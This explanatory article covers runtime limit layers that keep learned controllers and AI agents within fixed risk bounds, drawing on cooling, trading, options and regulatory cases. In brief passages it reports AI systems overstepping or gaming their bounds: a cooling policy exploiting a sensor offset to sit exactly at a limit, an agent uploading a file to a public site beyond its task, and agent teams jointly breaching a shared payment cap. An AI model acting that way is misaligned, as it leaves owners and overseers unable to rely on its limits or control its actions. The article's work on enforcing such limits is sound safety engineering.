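# Separating Learning Components from Fixed Risk Limits in Autonomous Systems

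## What it means to separate a learner from its limits

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. In many such systems, part of the behaviour comes from a *learning component*, such as a neural network fitted to data or a program trained by trial and error. Separating this component from the system's risk limits means that it can propose actions but cannot carry them out unchecked. A *limit layer*, which the learning component cannot alter, compares each proposal with fixed bounds on quantities such as temperature, speed or money at risk, and then passes, changes or blocks it. Engineers have built such systems for data-centre cooling, taxiing aircraft, model-sized autonomous cars and trading software.

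### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 the AI company DeepMind and its owner Google built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and human operators decided whether to apply them. The operators learned new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. By August 2018 a successor system was controlling the cooling directly.

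Every five minutes, this cloud-based system took a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence, checked the rest against the operators' safety constraints, and chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use. It sent that choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints before carrying it out.

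The on-site check makes this a case of separation because the local system used its own list of limits. The cloud check ran in the same software as the networks, and its checks on future temperatures could be no more accurate than the networks' forecasts. Operators could also exit AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its earlier written rules.

Cooling efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 percent better nine months later. Google deliberately held the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and that an operator may learn little from them about its own site.

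DeepMind and Google next applied a similar algorithm at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, working with Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of 9 and 13 percent compared with Trane's rule-based controller, which had just been tuned. At Meta, a learned policy has set the airflow in a pilot region since 2021, while the permitted ranges of temperature (18 to 30°C) and humidity stay fixed. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports a 20 percent saving in fan energy.

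Gao later co-founded Phaidra. One of its products, Prism, is now going into data centres run by Aligned. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) describes Prism as a read-only layer that guides staff. This is closer to the 2016 arrangement than to the 2018 one, so the history does not show a steady increase in machine authority.

### One decision, from sensor to chiller

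Luo and colleagues give the standard vocabulary and enough detail to follow a single decision through a chiller plant, the machinery that cools a large building's water supply.

The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here through 50 measurements of temperature, water flow and equipment status, refreshed every five minutes. The *action* is what the system can set, here 12 quantities such as the target temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps running. The *reward* is the numerical score for each step, here the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximizes the expected total reward.

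A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and usually a factor that discounts later rewards. In this model, the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Real plants only approximate this, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge about their own.

A decision then runs as follows.

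1. The program generates up to 100,000 candidate actions, all of which respect 59 limits on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predict, for each candidate, the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 limited measurements will reach.
3. The program discards a candidate if a prediction comes too close to a bound. For an upper bound *u* the test is μ + ασ ≤ *u*, where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their spread and α is 1. Disagreement among the networks therefore counts against a candidate.
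4. Among the survivors the program usually takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. In 5 percent of cases it tries a promising but uncertain one, to gather data.
5. The building management system, which is the plant's ordinary control computer, runs its own safety checks and can modify the action before the equipment receives it.

Only the last step is fully a limit layer. Step 1 is fixed code, but it belongs to the proposing software. Step 3 works only if the learned predictions are right, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge.

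It is debatable whether the 2018 system used reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao describe prediction and selection but never use the term. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning but excludes Google's data centres until a public primary source shows that the system was more than a predictive controller. This question doesn't affect the separation between the learner and its limits, because the on-site check applies to the proposed settings regardless of how the cloud software chose them.

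### Hard limits, soft limits and the safe set

A *hard limit* is a bound that the system enforces by automatically blocking any breach. The 59 limits on settings were hard limits. At one site, a chiller's target temperature had to lie between 40 and 52°F, which a program can check by reading the proposed number. Breaching a *soft limit* produces a warning or a penalty, and a person can override the limit or the learner can trade it against reward.

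The 24 limits on measurements fitted neither description well. The water temperature in 15 minutes depends partly on weather and demand, so checking an action beforehand could not guarantee that the temperature would stay within its limit, and small breaches were tolerable. A soft limit would have needed a penalty for each breach, and the team found it very hard to get anyone to specify those penalties. They settled for filtering actions by their predicted effects and automatically removing the AI from control if a breach exceeded a set tolerance.

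A system can also be within its limits now but unable to stay there. For example, a server room may be one degree below its maximum temperature, with the chillers off and twenty minutes needed to restart them. No limit is broken yet, but no available action will prevent the breach. The *safe set* contains the states from which some sequence of available actions keeps the system within its limits, so this room is already outside it.

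When the limit layer refuses a proposal, a *fallback controller*, which is a simple, checked controller, takes over. In the Trane trials, this was the existing rule-based program, which ran by default. The learned system's proposals took effect only after an operator flipped a switch, and someone had to flip it again after a manual shutdown.

The *trusted part* is the hardware, software and data that must work correctly for the limits to hold. At the chiller plant, it included the management system, the values entered as limits and the temperature sensors. Luo and colleagues found a chiller whose own sensor read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe. The learned policy exploited this difference by setting the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F at the pipe, exactly the upper limit. This was allowed because the limit applied to the pipe sensor's reading. If the pipe sensor had read 2°F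 too low, the same check would have allowed water that was too warm.

### Why builders keep the two apart

Under DO-178C, aviation's strict software standard, developers show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. They trace code back to requirements and measure whether the tests have exercised the program's whole structure. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that nothing in the source code of a learned component can be traced to design intent. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights that no one wrote. Testing every input is infeasible when the inputs are camera images, and mathematical proof is also difficult for large networks. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, note that most formal methods have not scaled to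 networks with millions or billions of parameters.

Musau and colleagues therefore analyse the vehicle, not the network. Their software computes every position that a one-tenth-scale racing car could reach in the next moments under the current command, and a safety controller takes over if the car would hit an obstacle at any of them. They compare this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. Engineers call it the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified controller runs until a switch hands control to a verified one.

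Retraining is another reason to separate the learner from its limits. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so a safety argument based on its weights would have been out of date a day later. If the argument rests on the limit layer alone, the learner can change as often as its builders like. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give three conditions for this. The learner must have no other route to the equipment, the fallback must be sound, and the check must approve a whole *set* of actions that, with high probability, contains no unsafe one. The probability of a violation then has the same upper bound for any learner, even a hostile one.

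Testing proposals one at a time may not be enough. Suppose a statistical check wrongly admits a bad proposal 5 percent of the time, and the learner may try again after each refusal. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With fifty, it is 92 percent. This can happen even if the learner isn't hostile, because many planners retry as part of their normal operation. A check that compares a known number with a fixed cap has no such error rate, but its result can still be wrong if the starting state is recorded incorrectly.

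The case for separation also assumes that the check is simpler than what it checks, and Cofer asks whether that is always true. In his demonstration, a network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline. The team trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. But this required separate position estimates from GPS, conventional computer vision and inertial sensors, plus software to choose among them and to order the aircraft to slow or halt, which is a lot to verify. The argument is strongest where the quantity being limited is easy to measure, and it weakens as the check depends more on interpreting the surroundings.

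### A trading agent with two limits

One example is an agent that trades shares with a $100,000 account. Its state includes its cash, holdings, current prices and unfilled orders. Its actions are placing orders or doing nothing, and its reward is the change in the account's value. The learning component could be a reinforcement-learning policy or a language model that reads the news.

The owner limits the agent's exposure to $50,000 and its loss in any one day to $2,000. *Exposure* is the amount that can lose value or do harm if conditions turn against the system, which for this agent is the total market value of its positions. The exposure limit resembles the chiller plant's limits on settings, because software can calculate how much an order would add before sending it. The loss limit is more like the plant's limits on measurements, because prices can fall while the agent does nothing,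 and blocking its next order does not undo a loss on shares it already holds.

### Three places a limit can live

The owner's first option is to write the $50,000 cap into the *reward or the prompt*. The reward used in training can subtract a penalty when exposure gets too high, and a language model's prompt can include the cap as an instruction. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of this type used in a commercial data centre in China. For each temperature sensor, the reward falls by a weight times ln(1 + e^(T − ρ)), where T is the reading and ρ the threshold. The logarithm is under 0.01 at five degrees below the threshold and 0.69 at the threshold, and it soon grows by about one per degree as the temperature rises further. Other terms penalize fan speed and water use. The weights thus set how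 much extra heat is acceptable for a given energy saving.

Over 2,000 hours of operation in 2024, the system improved cooling efficiency by 14 to 21 percent without breaching the safety limits, and the operator let it control four cooling units, then six, then all of them in a room. This is good evidence that a penalty can teach sensible behaviour in the conditions the system met. But a penalty only discourages bad actions, and it can't block one if the policy chooses badly in a situation it has not seen. Prompts look even weaker. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes an agent for prediction markets, cites earlier work that found risk guidance in the prompt unreliable when a language model controls trading from end to end.

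The cap could also enter as a *training constraint*. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises reward while keeping a measured quantity, usually its average, below a threshold. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) gives the example of a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in Northern Europe, where agents trained this way took over the heating and cooling in 2020. The designer sets a threshold instead of guessing a penalty weight. But the threshold still affects only what the policy learns, and an agent whose average exposure is acceptable can be far over the cap on a particular afternoon.

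The remaining place for a limit is outside the learner, in a layer between its proposal and the market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, holds that any deployable agent needs exposure checks and position limits there. In the test platform of *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), the layer can reduce an order, block it or attach a note to it. An *intervention* is any instance of a limit layer changing or blocking a proposal. The layer can also remove the learner from control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reserves this step for when the assumptions behind the learned controller fail or correcting single actions no longer keeps the system safe.

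A designer can put the limit in all three places at once, and an agent that has learned to stay under $50,000 will trigger the outer check less often. But only the outer check enforces the limit regardless of what the agent learned. The agent in *Beyond Forecasting* has five such hard constraints, including a cap on total exposure and a halt on new positions once the account has fallen too far from its peak. The software applies them to every order before submission and records a reason for each rejection, so a reviewer can later see which limit stopped which trade.

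## Choosing what to limit and setting the numbers

A limit layer can enforce only the limits that people give it, so someone has to decide before the system runs which quantities to limit and where to set each bound. This takes five steps, shown here for the agent with the $100,000 share account.

1. *Name the harm.* The agent could lose more money than its owner can afford.
2. *Find a quantity that bounds the harm.* The market value of the shares bounds the loss on them, because a share price cannot fall below zero. The number of orders does not, because a single order can be for any amount.
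3. *Check that the layer can measure the quantity before the action takes effect.* Exposure passes this test and future losses do not, which is why builders often convert a limit on losses into a limit on exposure.
4. *Set the number*, here $50,000, and record the reason for it.
5. *Name who may change it.* The learning component must not be on that list.

### A small gift that emptied a wallet

In February 2026 the developer Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet holding $50,000 and told it to make $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began sending people small amounts as gifts. When a user asked for about $320 to treat a sick uncle, the agent sent all of its tokens.

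SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* summarises Pash's explanation. A crash had wiped the agent's recent memory, and after the restart it no longer knew that it already owned the 52 million tokens. It bought a small amount for the gift, looked up its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

The agent valued the transferred tokens at about $250,000, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), and ForkLog also reports $250,000. But the incident record in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000.

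Pash had deliberately put little effort into guardrails, and nothing between the agent and the wallet stopped it from sending hundreds of times more than it intended. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that software can check a payment against a cap or a list of permitted recipients without determining what the agent intended. A cap of $500 per transfer would have allowed the intended gift and blocked the mistaken transfer.

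A cap in dollars requires a price, and reported values of this transfer differ by a factor of ten. A cap on the number of tokens, or on the share of the wallet's balance that can be transferred at once, requires only the wallet's own records.

### Order size and worst-case loss

The size of a position is a good guide to the worst possible loss for shares that an agent has bought outright, but not for options. A *put option* gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the *strike*, until a set date. The seller of the put collects a fee and must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer asks, however far the market price has fallen.

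Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, give an example with two puts. An agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95, and it receives $1 per share on balance. If the share price is *S* when the options expire, the loss per share is

max(100 − *S*, 0) − max(95 − *S*, 0) − 1.

Below $95 the two puts offset each other, so the loss stays at 5 − 1 = $4 per share, or $400 for a contract of 100 shares. If the agent leaves out the put it was going to buy, the middle term disappears. The shares could become worthless, and the loss would then be 100 − 1 = $99 per share, or $9,900 per contract. (This keeps the fee at $1 for simplicity. A put sold alone would earn somewhat more.)

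A cap of ten contracts per order allows both versions, but a cap of $1,000 on the worst-case loss allows one pair of puts and blocks the single put. The difference is larger for a *call option*, which obliges its seller to deliver shares at a fixed price. A seller who owns no shares and has bought no other call has no limit on the possible loss, because the share price can rise indefinitely.

The better check is also easy to compute. When all the options in an order expire together, the loss at expiry changes linearly between strikes, so software only has to calculate it at a price of zero and at each strike, then check whether it keeps growing above the highest strike. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers do this for the whole order and for each option in it, because the sale may go through before the purchase that protects it. One of the projects they examined avoids that risk by sending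 both parts to the broker as a single order.

### What options agents actually enforce

To find out how common such checks are, Wang and Saxena screened 765 GitHub repositories. Of these, 215 contained options agents built on language models, or tools for such agents, and 198 of those dated from 2026. The researchers then scored 26 systems, including eight interfaces that brokers offer to agents, on 18 safeguards. A safeguard earned full marks only if code or platform policy enforced it outside the model. An instruction in a prompt earned partial marks, as did a check that the agent itself could clear.

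Twenty-two of the 26 systems can place orders. Ten of those 22 enforce some limit outside the model before a trade, and 4 compute a maximum loss and enforce it. Thirteen of the 26 can lose an unbounded amount, and 4 of these 13 already cap order size.

The figure of 10 out of 22 probably overstates how common these limits are. Wang and Saxena picked nine of the systems to show a variety of designs, and six of the ten with limits are in that group. The rest of the sample includes every broker interface they found and every project they found with at least 20 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. In that group, only 4 of the 15 systems that can trade enforce a limit outside the model.

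The study assessed documents and published code without running the agents. One person and a language model did the scoring. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous options agent. Their counts therefore show what the designs permit, but not how often it happens.

A system needs a limit on losses even when a person approves every order. Two of the broker products require this approval and still allow unbounded losses. A customer who sees an order that pays a fee may not notice that the protective option is missing.

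The brokers Alpaca and Robinhood do not let agents sell uncovered options, and this restriction holds however the agent is written. Losses can still be large, because a customer with enough cash in the account may sell a put alone and could lose nearly the full strike price.

### Repeated actions and groups of agents

A cap on each action does not limit the combined effect of many actions. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example, although the software involved was written by programmers rather than learned. A function called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. During development, Boeing raised the limit on each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of tail movement. But MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots had countered it, so the cap on each activation did not limit the total movement.

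Indonesia's transport safety committee, in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, listed these repeated activations, which a faulty sensor reading had set off, among the problems the crew could not manage. After a second crash, in Ethiopia, Boeing changed the software so that it activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Boeing also limited the movement so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

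Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose a pair of ceilings for agents that deal with customers, for example by granting refunds. If *v*(*a*) is the size of action *a*, the agent may act alone only when

*v*(*a*) ≤ κ,

and the total over a recent period must also stay under a second ceiling:

Σ *v*(*a*) ≤ *K*.

If κ is $200 per refund and *K* is $2,000 over 24 hours, the agent could grant ten $200 refunds in that period before having to stop. Any refund over $200 goes to a person for approval. For actions without a price, such as suspending an account, the institution sets its own scale of severity.

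The period should be rolling, because if the total reset at midnight, the agent could pay out $2,000 just before and another $2,000 just after. Aldridge and Krawciw propose this design but do not test it, though the arithmetic is correct as long as the software records every action.

The simplest cumulative limit is a separate account. According to Finder, Robinhood gives each customer's agent its own separately funded account. Wang and Saxena say that such a limit should also cover borrowed money, and that the agent should never be able to draw on the owner's main account.

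Limits can also apply to each *counterparty*, meaning the person, company or event on the other side of the action. A list of permitted recipients is the strictest version, since it sets the limit for everyone else at zero. Such a list can restrict transfers of data as well as money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes an OpenAI agent that uploaded a workbook to a public file-sharing site during training, although its task called for local files. Software that recorded each upload's destination could have checked it against a list of approved hosts.

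The prediction-market agent in *Beyond Forecasting* combines several of these limits. It buys contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so the price paid is the most it can lose. A cap on the stake is therefore also a cap on the worst-case loss, as it is not for options. In full, its five hard constraints are:

- a cap on each trade
- a cap on all open positions together
- a cap on all contracts that depend on the same event, since these may lose together
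- a stop-loss, which closes a position once it has lost a fixed fraction of its cost
- a halt on new positions when the account has fallen too far from its peak.

The three caps apply before money is at risk, while the stop-loss and the halt respond to losses after they occur. The account's fall from its peak is (W_max − W)/W_max, where W is its current value and W_max is its highest value so far. An account that drops from a peak of $1,000 to $800 has fallen by 20 percent.

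*Beyond Forecasting* replayed archived decisions to measure the risk layer's effect. With a flat stake of $10, trading on every favourable forecast lost 10.7 percent of the money staked over 58 trades. With the risk layer, the agent made 42 of those trades and lost 4.7 percent. This does not show that the caps caused the improvement, because the layer also rejected trades based on stale data or forecasts with low confidence.

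Several agents can break a shared limit even when each stays within its own. *EAIR* (2026) simulated teams of language-model agents that could pay compensation to customers. Each agent could approve payments of up to $20, and the team had a cap of $40 per quarter. The teams exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of these the excess came from payments by several agents that were each permitted individually. The agents had access to the shared cap, but no software checked each new payment against it.

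### Charging actions to a shared budget

A shared budget makes that cap a hard limit. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents working for one company. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss per day. When a supplier's prices jumped, many agents decided to buy at the same time. Every order was within its own cap, but the total exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, the average was 48 times.

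Mohammadi's alternative charges each action to a common account before it takes effect. The charge is an estimate of the money that would be lost after refunds and cancellations, set high enough to cover 95 percent of cases. In the simulation this came to 52 percent of an order's value, so a $20,000 order used up $10,400 of the budget. If *R* is the amount that pending actions have reserved, *C* the amount that completed actions have used and *c* the new charge, the software allows an action only when

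*R* + *C* + *c* ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the budget. It makes this check for the agent, for the workflow the agent belongs to and for the whole company. The check and the reservation have to happen as one step. Otherwise two agents could read the same balance and both spend it.

None of the 300 runs with this budget exceeded the tolerance. The average loss was about 48 percent of the tolerance, because a typical order lost 25 percent of its value while the system charged 52 percent against the budget. A circuit breaker that tripped only once losses reached the tolerance let them end slightly above it when loss data arrived immediately, and at 2.2 times the tolerance when the data arrived late.

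The budget works well only if its charges are accurate. When Mohammadi halved them, 32 percent of runs exceeded the tolerance while the account still showed money available. Quadrupling them was safe, but only 5 percent of the proposed spending went through. Overcharging is the better mistake because people will quickly notice that the agents can buy almost nothing.

Shared causes are harder to handle. When the price jump also made orders harder to cancel, so that the company recovered 25 percent of their value instead of 75, 59 percent of runs exceeded the tolerance. The charges assumed each order would have its usual chance of a refund. Mohammadi regards pricing such connections as the main unsolved problem.

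*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sets the charge for each action by comparing it with a fixed safe alternative. For a large refund, the alternative is a draft that waits for a person's approval. The charge is the extra risk of paying the refund immediately. If the remaining reserve cannot cover the charge, the software uses the safe alternative.

Chen also keeps a separate cap above which refunds count as large, and this cap does not rise with the budget. Otherwise, an agent with a large reserve could have big refunds treated as small ones. But refunds under the cap carry no charge, so a builder would want another limit on their total.

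### Setting the number

A builder can often set a limit by working backwards from the harm the owner would accept. If the owner of the trading agent accepts a loss of $2,000 and each pair of options can lose up to $400, the agent may hold five pairs. This assumes that all five could fail together, which is sensible when they depend on the same share. Allowing more than five means relying on an estimate of how likely they are to fail together.

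A limit should not depend on how confident the learning component is. In the *Beyond Forecasting* replay, one strategy staked more money where the forecast differed more from the market price. It lost 55.5 percent of its stakes, while flat stakes on the same trades lost 10.7 percent, because it put the most money on forecasts that were confident but wrong.

The full agent also varied its stakes, using a quarter of the *Kelly bet*, which is the stake that maximises long-run growth when the probabilities are correct. If *p* is the forecast probability, *q* the price and *W* the account's value, the stake is

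¼ × (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) × *W*.

For a forecast of 60 percent, a price of 50 cents and a $1,000 account, this gives $50. That strategy made 15.9 percent, but a forecast of 95 percent would have raised the stake to $225 whether or not the forecast was right. The fixed caps limit the stake when the forecast is wrong.

A tighter limit also blocks useful work. With a budget equal to the company's tolerance, Mohammadi's agents could make all their routine purchases before the price jump but only 14 percent of those the jump prompted. Afterwards, even routine purchases had to wait until the budget was renewed. Halving the budget still allowed 93 percent of routine purchases. Doubling it allowed more of the purchases prompted by the jump, but a third of the runs then exceeded the tolerance.

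Numbers that work in one setting may not work in another. Chen tested the same scheme in four settings, including database changes, retail service and airline bookings. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority to act ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a 22-fold difference.

A ceiling can also depend on test results. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) places agents in tiers by their results on robustness tests, and each tier has its own ceiling on exposure. An agent's weakest result determines its tier, and the ceiling falls as the results get older unless the agent passes again. This gives builders an orderly way to raise a limit, but they still need another way to set the dollar ceiling for each tier. An agent may also do better in tests than in use.

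### Pre-trade rules as a checklist

Securities regulators already list limits for automated trading, and builders in other fields can use these lists as a checklist. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers with direct access to a market. In the EU, the RTS 6 standard covers firms that trade by algorithm. Both apply whether or not the program has learned its behaviour.

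| What the limit covers | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an order | Reject orders outside appropriate price bounds | Price collars |
| Size of an order | Reject orders outside appropriate size bounds | Maximum value and maximum volume |
| Repetition | Reject apparent duplicates and check orders over short periods | Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
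| Rate | No separate limit on messages | Maximum number of messages to the market |
| Total exposure | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the firm | Market and credit risk limits |
| Permission | Block restricted securities and unauthorised users | Block traders from instruments they have no permission to trade |

The American rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires software or staff to reject an order before it enters the market if it would exceed a threshold. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the check must be automatic if any electronic system helps to carry out the trade.

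Neither rule sets a single dollar figure for every firm. The SEC staff expect a broker to use its judgement, based on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns. The broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits exposure and how it checks that the threshold is still appropriate. A cap far above anything the customer could plausibly trade would be hard to defend.

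The American rule also puts financial limits under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so neither a customer nor an affiliated company can raise a limit during the day. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Aldridge and Krawciw want a similar division for AI agents, in which people independent of the team that builds the agent set and review its limits.

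Sometimes a firm has a good reason to exceed a limit. RTS 6 allows this for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk department verifies it and a designated person authorises it. Mohammadi's system creates a separate, recorded allowance for each exception and leaves the normal budget unchanged, so one approved exception doesn't become the new limit for everything that follows.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

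On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order-routing software. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the fault arose because a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after filling the customers' orders. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

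Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount because the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. Staff could see positions on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts. The SEC also found that Knight lacked an adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Such a check would have needed only a rule that the router must not trade more shares than customers had asked for, with no forecast or estimate of risk.

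Wang and Saxena found a similar gap in 2026. The broker Webull's interface for agents has controls on the value and quantity of orders, but neither of the two routines that check options orders uses them. In both cases, a reviewer who only looked for a limit in the code would have found one. The reviewer also has to trace an order along its actual route and confirm that exceeding the limit stops the order.

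At Citigroup's London broker, some limits blocked orders and others only produced warnings. On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million in the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 notice, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the remaining $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

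The regulator found that the firm had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. A pop-up listed warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down to read them all. A hard block would not have needed a very precise limit. Even a cap of $5.8 billion, a hundred times the intended sale, would have stopped the entire order.

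## What training and instructions can and cannot enforce

Limits in a learner's training or prompt cannot block an action, but they can make breaches rarer. How much rarer depends on the method and the task.

### Limiting an average cost

The standard model for training with limits is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost and a budget to the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process. The *cost* is a number, never negative, that measures the harm or risk in each step. A complete run of the system is an *episode*, with total reward *R* and total cost *C*. Training looks for the policy that solves

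maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the budget and E is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. A system with several limits has a cost and a budget for each.

Suppose the owner of the trading agent treats each day as an episode and defines the cost as the amount by which the day's loss exceeds the $2,000 limit. The owner sets *d* at $50. One policy stays within the limit on 99 days out of 100 and exceeds it by $4,500 on the remaining day. Its average cost is $45, so it passes. Another policy exceeds the limit by $60 every day and fails, although it never loses more than $2,060 in a day.

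If the days are independent, the first policy has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of breaching the limit at least once in a year of 250 trading days. Even though training has met its constraint, the owner should expect two or three losses of $6,500 a year.

Other constraints are stricter than a limit on the average. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a pointwise limit, which must hold at every step, and a *chance constraint*, which requires the system to stay in safe states throughout a run with probability at least 1 − δ. An owner who accepted at most a 5 percent chance of any breach in a year would reject the policy above.

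Another option is to set the budget at zero. Because costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if breaches have zero probability. *SB-TRPO* (2025) recommends this for catastrophic failures, where no positive amount is acceptable. But a training program can only estimate the average. A policy that breaches its limit on 3 percent of days still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 test days without a breach.

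### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train under a budget is to turn the constraint into a penalty whose size adjusts during training. The method combines reward and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[*R*] − λ(E[*C*] − *d*).

Here π is the policy and λ, the *multiplier*, is the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost, *Ĉ*.
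2. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, using the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(*Ĉ* − *d*)), where α sets how fast the multiplier changes.

The multiplier therefore rises while cost exceeds the budget and falls while cost is below it, so the program finds the penalty weight itself. Designers can add this method to almost any learning algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, adds it to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

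*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that, in the limit of infinite data, the method converges to the best policy that meets the constraint. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the convergence proofs assume a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. Many policies during training may therefore break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

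The multiplier also tends to overshoot. Suppose the budget is $50, α is 0.01 and λ starts at 1.0. The average costs in five successive rounds of training are $80, $70, $50, $30 and $20. The multiplier then goes to 1.3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.0. It is highest when the cost reaches the budget, so it keeps pushing the cost down below the budget. After the fifth round it is back at 1.0, the value at which the cost was $80, so the cost is likely to climb again.

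The cause is that λ is a running total of past violations. Control engineers call this *integral control*, and Stooke and colleagues found its usual symptom in their training runs: the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Their remedy borrows from the PID controller, a standard industrial device. If Δ is the current cost minus the budget, the new rule is

λ = max(0, *K*ₚΔ + *K*ᵢ × (sum of past Δ) + *K*_d × (recent change in Δ)).

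The proportional term responds to a violation immediately, and the derivative term responds to a rising cost before it exceeds the budget. This damped the oscillations in tests, but the designer now has to choose three constants. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which describes a widely used set of simulated safety tasks, warns that too large a *K*ₚ makes the multiplier oscillate and too large a *K*_d makes it oversensitive to noise.

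*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates and corrects for the disturbances that policy changes cause, and gradually tightens the budget from the initial cost to *d*. In a simulated racing-car task, ordinary PPO-Lagrangian was over the limit for 80.9 percent of training, the PID version for 72.3 percent and the new method for 47.1 percent. This is a large improvement, but a learner that is over the limit for nearly half its training shouldn't train on real equipment without another safeguard.

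Violations continued after training. On a simulated swimming task, the trained policies of the PID and ADRC versions had violation rates between 12 and 38 percent.

### Constrained policy optimization

A Lagrangian program raises its penalty after it has measured a violation. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017, tries to avoid updates that would cause one. At each update it solves

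maximise *g*ᵀ*x* subject to *c* + *b*ᵀ*x* ≤ 0 and ½*x*ᵀ*Hx* ≤ δ.

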